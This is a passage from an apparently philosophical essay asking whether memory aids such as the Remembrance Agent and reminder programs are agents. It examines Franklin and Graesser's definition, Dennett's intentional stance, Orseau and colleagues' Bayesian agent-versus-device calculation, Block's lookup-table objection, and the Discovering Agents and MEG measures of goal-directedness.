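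Franklin and Graesser's definition can accommodate this, because it requires only a goal that someone has designed in. But the goal designed into the program is to find matching words, and helping the user is its designers' goal. A human assistant who kept recommending a professor's own articles to her would soon notice that something was wrong. The Remembrance Agent could not notice this, though Rhodes and Starner planned to have it learn from which suggestions its user opened.

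### Feedback through the user

It is harder to say whether the Remembrance Agent affects what it will later sense. It would do so most directly if it based its next suggestions on a suggested document that the user had opened, but Rhodes and Maes say it doesn't do this unless the user changes a setting. By default, then, its suggestions can affect its later input only by affecting what the user goes on to read or write.

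A memory aid's suggestions sometimes change its later input. Rhodes and Starner mention that a suggestion line may supply the spelling of a surname, so the user doesn't need to open the message. Once she types the name, it is part of the text that the program reads next, and the program may find more messages from the same person. The input changes only because she read the suggestion and decided to use it.

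Franklin and Graesser say that an agent needs nobody to interpret and use its output. A spell checker that corrects mistakes as they occur meets this condition because it changes the text itself. The Remembrance Agent can only make suggestions, which its user has to interpret and use. The user is part of the program's environment and can be compared to the air in a heated room, since the program's feedback runs through her as a thermostat's runs through the air. The comparison fails on Franklin and Graesser's condition, however, because the air doesn't interpret anything.

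Taken literally, though, the condition would exclude too much. A secretary who reminds her employer of a meeting has acted, even though she relies on him to understand her and go to it. Reminding someone is a way of affecting that person, and it would be odd if a memory aid had to do something other than remind to count as an agent. It seems better to read the condition as excluding programs that need a person to operate them, and to allow feedback through the user.

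But then the payroll program may qualify after all. An employee disappointed by her payslip may work extra hours, which the program will read the next month. If that counts as feedback, only the requirement to act over time excludes the program, and a version that started itself every month might meet that too. Franklin and Graesser could reply that an agent acts *so as to* affect what it senses. Nobody designs a payroll program to change people's working hours, whereas the Remembrance Agent's designers did want it to influence what people wrote. I think this reply succeeds, but it means that to apply the clause we have to know what a program is for as well as what it does.

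The feedback also stops when nobody pays attention. Rhodes found that people who wore the later version for a few weeks tended to distrust its display, because it always showed suggestions even when none was especially relevant. They ignored it unless they were already looking at the screen or expected to find something there. On Franklin and Graesser's account, the program would be like the robot in the dark, because it would be an agent only while its wearer paid attention. They could accept this, since they say that agency depends on the environment, but it makes an aid's status depend on its user's state of mind.

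### An experiment with unasked suggestions

Rhodes and Maes tested whether unprompted suggestions change what people do. They recruited 27 people at MIT and asked them to write a newspaper-style article about housing there, a controversial subject on campus. A control group of 14 had a text editor and a page for searching the archives of *The Tech*, a campus newspaper. The other 13 also had the Remembrance Agent and Margin Notes, a related program that adds suggestions to web pages. Everyone had access to the same 16,240 articles.

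The people with the agents viewed an average of 7.3 different articles and the control group viewed 2.8, a statistically significant difference. Those with the agents viewed an average of 4.9 articles through the Remembrance Agent and 1.9 through the search page, and they did not search significantly less than the control group. So the suggestions seem to have added to their searches rather than replaced them. One person with the agents thought the Remembrance Agent's suggestions were less relevant than the search results, but added that they "would never bother using the search engine".

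These averages leave out two people in the control group who had viewed unusually many articles. Rhodes and Maes excluded them using a standard rule for outliers, but this widened the gap between the groups. One had finished early and was reading about other subjects, which is a good reason to exclude him. The other knew little about housing and wrote about the newspaper's coverage instead, which seems a reasonable way to complete the task.

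The experiment is good evidence that people will read things they wouldn't have searched for if a program puts them on the screen. It is weaker evidence that the program's choice of articles mattered, because no group received a fixed list of articles about housing, which might also have led people to read more. A printed list is not an agent by any definition, so we can't conclude from an increase in reading that an agent caused it.

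A blind comparison of the essays found no significant difference between the groups in the number of facts, the references to *The Tech* or the overall quality. Rhodes and Maes conclude that people with such programs "actually retrieve and use more information", but their figures support the claim about retrieving information much better than the claim about using it. The essays varied a lot, and with only 25 people the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

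The essays also bear on the feedback clause, because they were the text that the Remembrance Agent was reading. If its suggestions affected its later input, they did so largely by changing what people wrote, and the study found no clear difference there. There could still have been feedback, since a single borrowed phrase would change the program's input without changing an essay's score, and two people said that the program had supplied facts to support their opinions. Rhodes (2000), in *Just-In-Time Information Retrieval*, also reports that in many months of ordinary use, the information sometimes changed the task that a person was working on, which is better evidence of feedback than the experiment provides.

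Rhodes and Maes use the word "agent" for software that is long-lived, watches an environment, and can act based on that environment without direct intervention by the user. This definition doesn't require feedback or an agenda, so their program, the Remembrance Agent, satisfies it even if everyone ignores its suggestions.

### Too many agents?

Many people will feel that a definition is wrong if it counts a thermostat as an agent. Franklin and Graesser agree that their class of agents is probably too large to be useful as it stands. They propose dividing it by adding properties, as mathematicians do when they start with a very general kind of space and narrow it to the kinds they want to prove theorems about. The added properties can include learning, communicating, moving from one machine to another, or acting without a script.

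They also describe an older classification by Jose Brustoloni, who distinguished regulation agents, planning agents and adaptive agents. A regulation agent reacts to each input as it arrives, and neither plans nor learns. The thermostat is a regulation agent, and so, it seems, is the Remembrance Agent in its original form, though it stores much more information. An AI assistant that works out the steps for booking an appointment would be a planning agent. If it also learned from its user's reactions, it would be an adaptive agent. These differences matter more to someone choosing a memory aid than the fact that all of them are agents.

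This is a good answer to the complaint that the definition is useless. "Living thing" covers both bacteria and humans, and it is still a useful term. But Franklin and Graesser have some trouble counting a thermostat as an agent. They list four properties that every agent has by their definition. One is being goal-oriented, which they explain as not simply acting in response to the environment. A thermostat simply acts in response to its environment, so they would have to weaken this property or stop counting the thermostat as an agent.

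Someone might also object that the definition is false because a thermostat doesn't really act or have an agenda. Dividing agents into subclasses doesn't answer this objection, and Franklin and Graesser don't try to answer it. Following Russell and Norvig, they say the issue is what is useful in communicating about agents, not what is true or false. That may be enough for an engineer. But it makes whether a memory aid is an agent partly a question about how we want to talk, and philosophers who think agents differ in kind from other things will want a better answer.

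The makers of the Remembrance Agent were also careful about the word "intelligent". Maes said in 1997 that she preferred not to speak of "intelligent agents" or "autonomous agents", because those terms caused even more problems than "agent" did. Rhodes treats intelligence mainly as a property of a whole system that includes a person, her culture and the tools available to her. In his view, the Remembrance Agent is an artificial agent that contributes to an intelligent system but needn't be intelligent itself.

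### Shneiderman and Maes on control

Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, debated at two conferences whether people should want such programs. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had introduced the term "direct manipulation" for software in which people point at what they want, see the result immediately and can reverse it. Maes thought people would increasingly have to delegate tasks to software.

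Shneiderman demonstrated FilmFinder, a program that plots films on a chart by year and popularity. The user sees the whole collection and narrows it down herself, moving sliders to remove films that are too long or of the wrong kind. The titles appear when fewer than 25 films remain. Shneiderman also showed a chart of about 4,700 young offenders, on which some unexpected lines turned out to represent people the police had arrested in drug raids. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns a person can see in a tenth of a second.

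His main concern was responsibility, by which he seems to have meant answering for one's decisions rather than paying for damage. If people understand and control what a program does, they can take responsibility for the result. He argued that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents undermines this because it suggests that the computer is responsible when a programmer or an operator really caused the failure. He did not object to automation itself. He was happy for a car engine to adjust itself in many ways that the driver never sees, as long as the car responded predictably when she pressed the pedal.

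Maes replied that agents were meant to work alongside direct manipulation, and that users should be able to bypass them. But she thought nobody could display the whole web as neatly as a collection of films, since it is unstructured and constantly changing. People also have too much to keep track of. One of her examples was the Remembrance Agent, which showed her earlier messages from whoever had just written to her, including some she might have forgotten to answer. She accepted that delegation means giving up some control. When she takes her car to a mechanic, she doesn't know exactly how he will repair it, and she doesn't mind if he does the job well enough. She agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but saw no reason to think this was more of a problem for agents than for other software.

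Maes also considered the charge, which she associated with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, that agents make their users stupid. Thamus made a similar prediction about writing. Maes conceded that the charge was partly true, since people who never repair their cars won't learn how to, but said she would rather learn other things. Her answer is more convincing for cars than for memory, because a driver knows when her car has broken down, but people often don't know that they have forgotten something.

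That difference gives Maes her strongest argument about memory aids. Direct manipulation requires the user to begin, and users can't look for something they don't know they have forgotten. Shneiderman could reply that a good overview solves part of the problem, because people can recognise things they couldn't have recalled. Someone who looks at a chart of films may see one she had meant to watch. But she has to open the chart first, and nothing may prompt her to do so. Eric Horvitz later proposed combining automated services with direct manipulation, and illustrated the idea with Lookout, a system for scheduling meetings.

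Shneiderman's demand for predictability is still important, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Maes said she had concentrated on tasks where mistakes had minor consequences, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. A wrong email suggestion from the Remembrance Agent wastes a moment of its user's time, but someone who relies on a program to remind her to take her medicine may not discover a missed reminder until she is ill.

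## Agency as the best explanation of behaviour

Someone who relies on a program to remind her about her medicine could predict what it will do by learning its rules and working out what follows from them. Or she could assume it is trying to get her to take her tablets, and expect it to do whatever would help. On one influential view, the program is an agent if the goal predicts its behaviour better than the mechanism does. This view allows for borderline cases, unlike Franklin and Graesser's definition, which counts a thermostat as an agent outright.

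### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971). His *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to a thing's material and surroundings, as a cook does in a small way when she predicts what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. In the design stance, we ignore the material and assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and we predict that it will act accordingly.

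The design stance is enough to predict what an ordinary alarm clock will do. Saying that the clock wants its owner out of bed wouldn't improve our predictions, since it rings even if she is already up.

We could take the intentional stance towards anything. Dennett imagines describing the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But we already knew that the lectern would stay where it is, and we chose the beliefs and desires to match, so the description gives us no new predictive power. The same is true of saying that a notebook wants to keep its owner's secrets.

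The intentional stance often lets us predict what people will do when no other method is practical. Suppose a woman hears over the telephone that the caller is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. Dennett imagines a Martian so good at physics that it could predict this from the movements of particles. He argues that the Martian would still be missing something real. A stockbroker can order the same shares with many different finger movements, and the market will respond the same way, but the Martian would see only the movements. Dennett concludes that we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective matter.

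Dennett treats the thermostat as a borderline case. The intentional stance works on it, since we can predict that the boiler will switch off when the thermostat "believes" the room is warm enough. But an engineer who understands the mechanism doesn't need the stance, and the beliefs are hardly about temperature, because the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagines improving the thermostat bit by bit, giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs it could do and makes its beliefs more definitely about heat and about this room. He thinks there is no "magic moment" at which real beliefs begin.

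Jonathan Bennett argues in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that goals help explain behaviour when they unite cases that no single mechanism covers. An animal may look for food in many ways, each in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation will cover just this behaviour. The goal of getting food unites these cases. A thermostat's behaviour doesn't need a goal to unite it, because one simple mechanism already covers every case.

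### From stances to probabilities

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description. An observer can describe a system as a device by giving a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent by giving a goal and working out which actions would best achieve it. Every physical system can be described in both ways, so they ask how probable each description is for an observer who sees only what the system does.

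They think a thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "if the temperature is too low, start heating", and the goal description, "keep the temperature close to the setting", are about equally simple. One part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, can play at a high level by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. A full mechanical description of this part would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short. The models behind AI assistants also consist largely of such numbers, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the intentional stance increasingly useful for predicting AI agents.

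The observer doesn't know which device she might be looking at, so she considers many. Each possible rule gives some probability to the behaviour she has seen, and she takes a weighted average of these probabilities, which Orseau and colleagues call M_d. She then does the same for goals. For each goal she works out the best action in every situation, allows that an agent may sometimes fail to take it, and finds how probable the observed behaviour would be. The average over all the goals is M_g. If she began by thinking that a device and an agent were equally likely, she can apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

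P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The averaging stops the observer from favouring complicated descriptions too readily. Among a million possible rules, one will probably fit the behaviour perfectly. But the observer couldn't have known in advance which one, so it has only a small weight in the average.

### A reminder program in numbers

Suppose a program checks on its user ten times, and each time it either sounds a reminder or waits. An observer thinks the program is equally likely to have any of four goals: getting the user to take her tablets, drink some water, stretch her legs, or ring her sister. All ten choices are the best ones for getting her to take her tablets.

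When each choice has two options and one is best, the formula for a single goal is 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)], where T is the number of choices, k is how many of them were best, and C(T, k) is the number of ways of picking k things out of T. For the tablets goal, T and k are both 10 and C(10, 10) is 1, so the score is 1/11. Multiplying the observer's probabilities for the ten choices gives the same result. She gives the best option a probability of 1/2 before the first check, 2/3 after one success, then 3/4, and so on up to 10/11. The goal has a weight of 1/4, so it contributes 1/44 to M_g.

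The example leaves out the other three goals. This is usually safe, because if each of them favoured the observed choice five times out of ten, together they would add only about 0.0003 to the figure of 0.0227. It would not be safe if one of them had favoured the opposite choice every time, because the formula allows for any degree of reliability, including none, and a program that always thwarted a goal would also score 1/11 for that goal.

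For devices, the observer keeps a separate count for each context, meaning each situation the device can distinguish. Suppose the user is in the kitchen, where she keeps her tablets, at all ten checks, and the program reminds her each time. There is only one context, so M_d is also 1/11. P(agent) is then (1/44) / (1/11 + 1/44) = 0.20.

Now suppose the checks find her twice in each of five contexts: in the kitchen, at her desk, on the sofa, driving, and asleep. The program reminds her in the first three and waits in the other two, and these are again the best choices. This time the observer has to learn what the device does in each context separately. In each one, the observer gives probability 1/2 to the first choice and 2/3 to the second, or 1/3 to the pair. For all five contexts, M_d is (1/3)^5, or 1/243, and P(agent) rises to about 0.85.

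The program behaved flawlessly both times, and it could even have been the same program. The verdicts differ because the mechanical description has more to cover in one case than in the other, which is Bennett's point about the animal. In the kitchen, "always remind" covers everything. The tablets goal predicts the same ten reminders, but the observer also has to guess which of the four goals the program has, so the odds are four to one against an agent. A thousand more reminders in the kitchen wouldn't change those odds, because they would support both descriptions equally. With five situations, the observer can't use the kitchen rule to predict what the device will do when the user is driving, but the tablets goal covers all five.

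We can repeat the calculation for a thermostat that reads "too cold" five times and "OK" five times and always responds correctly. With four possible goals, P(agent) is about 0.45, which is close to Dennett's borderline. After a hundred readings it would be 0.87, but it is hard to believe that watching a thermostat for longer should turn it into an agent. P(agent) rises because the formula assumes that the observer learns separately for each context that the device is consistent, but learns only once that the agent is. If she assumed instead that neither ever deviates, there would be four possible rules for the thermostat and four possible goals, and P(agent) would stay at exactly 0.5.

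### The grid-world experiments

Orseau and colleagues tested their method in a simulated grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A yellow triangle moved along paths that the experimenters chose. The only possible goals were to reach one of the four balloons. When the triangle was treated as a device, its next move depended on its last move and on what was in the cell in front of it, which gave 24 contexts and roughly 10^14 possible strict rules.

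The scores below are negative logarithms of the probability each average gave to the path, so lower scores are better. A difference of 7 means one description made the path about 1,100 times more probable than the other did.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
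| To the blue balloon by a slow route | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

A system can be inefficient and still count as an agent. The slow route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the balloon was hard to reach, and a simple reactive rule would probably have failed.

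An agent also doesn't have to keep the same goal. For the path that changed direction, Orseau and colleagues used a version of the method in which an agent could switch goals, with a probability that fell over time. Without this allowance, the agent score was 92.1, much worse than the device score. Similarly, a memory aid that moved from one errand to another would look like a device to an observer who expected it to have only one goal.

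A weakness of the method is that it compares only devices and agents, so a high probability for one may mean only that the other predicted the behaviour even worse. On the random path, P(agent) was 0.08, so by this method the triangle was probably a device, but neither description predicted the path well. Guessing that all four moves were equally likely would have scored 138.6, better than both.

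Orseau and colleagues argue that "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains the triangle's path without any intentions, though they admit that one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls. Their experiment didn't compare the rule with that goal, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals. The rule might well have been the better explanation anyway, since a system that only wanted to avoid walls could go almost anywhere in open space. The two kinds of explanation also relied on different information, since the calculations for goals used the triangle's position and the layout of the grid, while the devices responded only to the cell ahead and the last move.

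The experiments are best seen as a check that the formula gives sensible answers in clear cases. The experimenters chose the paths to illustrate particular kinds of behaviour and left any comparison with people's judgements to later research. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which tries a related method in more complex settings, also notes that the original tests used only small grids.

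### The lookup-table objection

The calculation uses only behaviour, so it cannot distinguish two systems that behave alike but work differently inside. Block had already argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that such differences matter to whether a system is intelligent. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations for up to an hour. The number of possible conversations is enormous but finite, so programmers could in principle list all those in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time the person types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. Its replies would always be sensible, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the credit for any clever pun it made would belong to the programmer who thought of it.

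Block says that the whole point of the machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence". He thinks a person could do the same. Someone with a memory like that of the mnemonist whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied could carry on a brilliant philosophical conversation if a team of philosophers had written it for him.

Block's objection about intelligence also applies to this account of agency. Suppose the makers of a reminder program list every sequence of situations it could encounter and write "remind" or "wait" beside each one, so that the program only looks up the answer. It would behave exactly like a program that planned how to get its user to take her tablets, so P(agent) would be the same for both. If agency requires planning, or any other particular process, the calculation can't show whether a program has it.

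A common reply is that nobody could make such a table. Block considers a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, which would allow 10^1500 different conversations of a hundred sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Dennett, responding to an early version of the paper, suggested that an intelligent system must give sensible answers *and* avoid this explosion in the resources it needs. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence. He adds that Dennett's amendment gives up the original position, because it makes intelligence depend partly on how the system works inside.

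Block is right about that, but granting it concedes little, because it requires only that the answers be produced in some efficient way, without specifying which. In practice, anyone who has a long and varied conversation with an AI assistant can be sure that it isn't reading from a complete list.

The reply does not help with simpler memory aids, because their tables can be tiny. The reminder program with five situations needs only five lines, which would fit on a card, and the calculation would still give 0.85. Orseau and colleagues could accept this, since they hold that a system may strongly invite the intentional stance even if it is entirely reactive. They also call P(agent) a subjective probability, which depends on what the observer knows. An observer who has read the card can predict all ten choices with certainty and does not need the goal to do so. Dennett would be less comfortable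 with this result, because he says it would be intolerable if something were a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's.

The two observers could disagree about new situations. If the user goes swimming, an observer using the tablets goal would predict that the program will wait, but the card has no line for swimming. If the program kept making the right choices in situations its makers hadn't listed, even the observer with the card would have a reason to use the goal. But we can't assume that it would. In an online discussion, *grokking the intentional stance*, one participant objects that success in the circumstances we have observed doesn't guarantee success in very different ones.

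Another response is to look inside the system. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal workings are consistent with its having beliefs and acting on them in the way that best serves its goal, instead of comparing how well different stances predict its behaviour. This comes closer to what Block wanted, but the observer needs to know much more than how the system behaves.

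### Does agency depend on the observer?

The calculation also depends on which goals the observer considers. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that, in their mathematical framework, every system behaves as if it had some goal and some beliefs, though these may be trivial, as with Dennett's lectern. They study what it means to treat something *as if* it were an agent, and leave open whether true agency requires more.

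*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) lets the observer exclude some trivial goals by considering only goals about the state of the world, not the system's own actions. The goal of ringing at seven predicts an alarm clock's behaviour perfectly, but only because it restates what the clock does. The goal of getting the sleeper up is about something beyond the clock, and it predicts the clock's behaviour less well.

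*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that every judgement about agency depends on the observer's choices. It starts from a definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to what it senses. The paper argues that each of these four conditions depends on a choice, and calls the choices together a reference frame.

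- **Boundary.** A person who uses a stick to feel her way could be an agent with or without the stick. Clark and Chalmers's dispute with their critics over Otto's notebook is about the same sort of choice.
- **Source of action.** Whether a system originates what it does can depend on which variables the observer includes in a causal model of it.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. The observer needs some further principle to dismiss this goal as meaningless.
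- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule produces different outputs for different inputs, which looks adaptive. It also produces the same output whenever the input is the same, which does not.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Their examples show that an observer often has several reasonable options, but she may still have a reason to prefer one. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the train or the platform, but once we have chosen, there is only one correct answer. Physics also has exact rules for converting one measurement into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency, and they acknowledge that they offer neither a rigorous definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof.

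The reminder program's same ten choices can give very different values of P(agent), depending on the observer's assumptions. Suppose the observer replaces the five situations with two, "she can take her tablets now" and "she can't". The program then makes six choices in one situation and four in the other, so M_d is 1/7 × 1/5, or 1/35, and P(agent) falls from 0.85 to 0.44. If the observer keeps the five situations but thinks at the start that only one program in ten is an agent, P(agent) falls to 0.38.

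These figures depend on the observer's assumptions, but anyone who makes the same assumptions will get the same figures, and some of the assumptions can be checked. A program that detects only its user's location and movement has no single signal for "she can take her tablets now", so an observer who sorts situations that way has to bring in the goal that the mechanical description was supposed to do without. The five contexts are therefore a better description of that program's mechanism, but they would be a worse one for a program with a button that its user pressed whenever she was free.

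Other choices are harder to defend. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may look like an agent under a version of their method that also accounts for computing time, because that version doesn't count the time agents spend planning. They propose to compensate by giving goals less weight. This is reasonable, but it adjusts the test to avoid an answer that seems wrong. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also raises the problem of how to distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it. We can't tell from ten well-timed reminders whether the program's goal is for its user to take her tablets or to take them with food.

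Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose between frames by their predictive or explanatory power, which they see as a natural extension of Dennett's idea. By this standard, the Remembrance Agent is fairly clearly better described as a device, although its makers called it an agent. It often suggested papers its user had written herself, which we could predict from its rule of matching words but not from a goal of showing her useful documents. Redefining its goal as displaying the closest matches would only restate the rule.

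## Agency as adapting to the effects of one's actions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system whose policy would have been different if its actions had affected the world differently. The Remembrance Agent's rule would stay the same even if its suggestions stopped helping anyone, so it would keep showing the closest matches to a user who only ever found distant ones useful.

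Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a rock and a firm. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. By this definition, only the firm is an agent. Kenton and colleagues think that the Bayesian comparison of agents and devices could wrongly count the rock as an agent, because the comparison is based only on what a system actually does, and the rock happens to do the ideal thing for stopping water.

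The definition also helps answer Block's lookup table objection. A reminder program that reads its five choices off a card would make the same choices even if reminders began to have the opposite effect, so it is not an agent, however sensible its choices are. But a much longer table could also list what to do after every possible record of successes and failures. A program using that table would meet the definition, and Block could raise the same objection again.

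### Events and mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so 75 per cent of the time the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. One set of variables describes the events in a single trial: the mouse's choice (D), where it ends up (X), and whether it gets the cheese (U). In a diagram, arrows run from D to X and from X to U, because each event affects the next.

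Another set of variables describes the mechanisms behind these events. The mechanism for X is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for U is how often the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism for D is the mouse's policy. If an experimenter pushes the mouse to the right once, she changes an event, and the mouse has no chance to adjust. If she starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, she changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about it over many trials.

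The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it aims right, and 0.30 if it aims left. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10 per cent of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will learn to aim left. They also swap if she leaves the cheese alone but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. So the diagram needs arrows to the mouse's policy from both of the other mechanisms. Someone who didn't know this could discover it by taking each pair of variables in turn, holding all the others fixed, changing one of the pair, and seeing whether the other responded.

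The mouse adapts to the ice as well as to the cheese, so these arrows don't yet identify its goal. The experimenter therefore makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the model, so that is the goal. The experimenter also has to rule out changes of policy that happen for no reason. If she removes the effect of the mouse's choice on where it ends up, moving the cheese should no longer change its policy. When a policy passes both checks, Kenton and colleagues classify the choice as a decision and conclude that there is an agent.

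### Reminders in two worlds

Suppose a woman has to take one tablet a day, and a reminder can sound at eight in the evening or eight in the morning. In one possible world, the evening world, she takes her tablet after an evening reminder and ignores a morning one. In the other, the morning world, she does the reverse. The two worlds differ only in the mechanism that determines how she responds. We want to know whether that difference changes the policy for timing the reminder.

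If she set an alarm for eight in the evening and never touched it again, it rings at that time in both worlds. She takes all her tablets in the evening world and none in the other. The alarm's policy is the same in both, so it is not an agent, and its success in the evening world is as accidental as the rock's.

But the owner would have set the alarm for the morning if she had known that she would ignore it in the evening. If we count her choice as part of the system, the policy does differ between the worlds, as long as the worlds already differ before she sets the alarm and she knows how she responds to it. She might not know, because people who forget things aren't always good judges of what will remind them. When she does know, the woman and her alarm together form a system that adapts, though only she does the adapting.

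Now suppose a program tries evening reminders for one week and morning reminders for the next, then keeps whichever led the woman to take more tablets, or the evening if there is a tie. In the evening world she takes seven tablets in the evening week and none in the morning week, and in the morning world the counts are reversed, so the program ends up with different policies. If the reminders made no difference, because she took her tablet every day or never took it, the weeks would tie and the program would choose the evening either way. By this definition the program is an agent, at least during the trial. From the third week it is just another alarm, and would keep the same time even if her habits changed. A program that repeated the trial every month would adapt again.

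A cruder program that switched to the other time whenever she missed a tablet would also settle on the right time in both worlds. But it would switch every day for a user who never took her tablets and never switch for one who always took them, although the timing made no difference to either. It therefore fails the check on changes that happen for no reason. The check seems too strict. Kenton and colleagues can guarantee correct results only for agents that always choose the best option and never change their policy needlessly, and few real programs or people are like that.

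### Counting the maker

Kenton and colleagues argue that an existing thermostat, which resembles the alarm, is not an agent because it would not adapt if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. They count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because training would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They see this as an insight rather than a defect, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

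But if we always counted the maker, almost anything designed would be part of an agent. A notebook manufacturer, for example, would have chosen different paper if ink had run on this kind. It is more natural to say that the manufacturer is an agent and the notebook is a product of its decisions.

Another of their examples supports this reading. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, the blueprint determines which thermometer gets built, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If a modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If she leaves out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that these labels depend on which variables the model includes. But in every version the label "decision" reflects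 a choice that somebody made, and it doesn't imply that the thermometer makes decisions. Likewise, a model that includes only the time of an alarm and the taking of a tablet may correctly show that someone chose the time for a reason, without showing who.

The method can also treat two agents as one. When a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it. The same problem could arise with any memory aid that adapted to its user and had exactly the same goal as she did. Clark and Chalmers might be less troubled, since they think a person and an object can together form a single agent, though sharing a goal isn't enough.

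### When nobody can run the experiment

The full procedure requires interventions on every mechanism, including the habits of the woman who uses the reminder program. Nobody can give her different habits for a month to see how the program responds, and trying would be dangerous if the reminders are for medicine. Kenton and colleagues claim only that the experiment is possible "in principle and under some assumptions", and they work through their own examples on paper.

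That may be enough when we know how a system works. Anyone who can read the code of the two-week program can tell what it would do in the morning world. Kenton and colleagues reason in this way about a proposed recommender system that would aim for the clicks a model of the user predicted, instead of real clicks, to remove the incentive to manipulate users' opinions. But if the model was trained on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions, and so the system's policy. The system may then be influencing people in a goal-directed way after all. The same could be true of a memory aid that aimed for the responses it predicted from its user.

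Code is much less informative when the system is a large trained model. Researchers can still test such a model with simulated users, which requires few resources and harms nobody. These tests can show that the model adapts to the changes researchers thought to simulate, but real users may change in other ways.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* criticises Kenton and colleagues' test for giving only a yes or no answer. It also objects that the test finds an agent only if the modeller labels some variables as mechanisms, even though she could describe the same mouse and cheese without those labels. It instead proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

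To calculate the score, we first choose a possible goal. We then work out how a system with that goal would behave at each level of competence, while assuming as little else about it as possible. The score is how much better the most accurate of these predictions does than random guessing. The paper's example is a mouse that can tell whether the cheese is to its left or right, each of which is equally likely. If it goes the right way with probability r, the score is

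MEG = ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A mouse that goes the right way 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69. A mouse that wanders at random scores 0.

In the evening world alone, the alarm its owner set once also scores 0.69, because it always chooses the better time. It scores 0.69 in the morning world alone too, where it always chooses the worse time. Like Orseau and colleagues' formula, MEG gives the same score for reliably defeating a goal as for reliably achieving it, although the paper mentions that a minus sign could distinguish the two. If a single model includes both worlds and makes them equally likely, the alarm is right half the time and its score falls to 0. The two-week program, once it has finished its trial, is right in both worlds and scores 0.69. So MEG can separate the program from the alarm, but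 only if the modeller thinks to include the other world. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* leaves an interventional version of MEG for later research.

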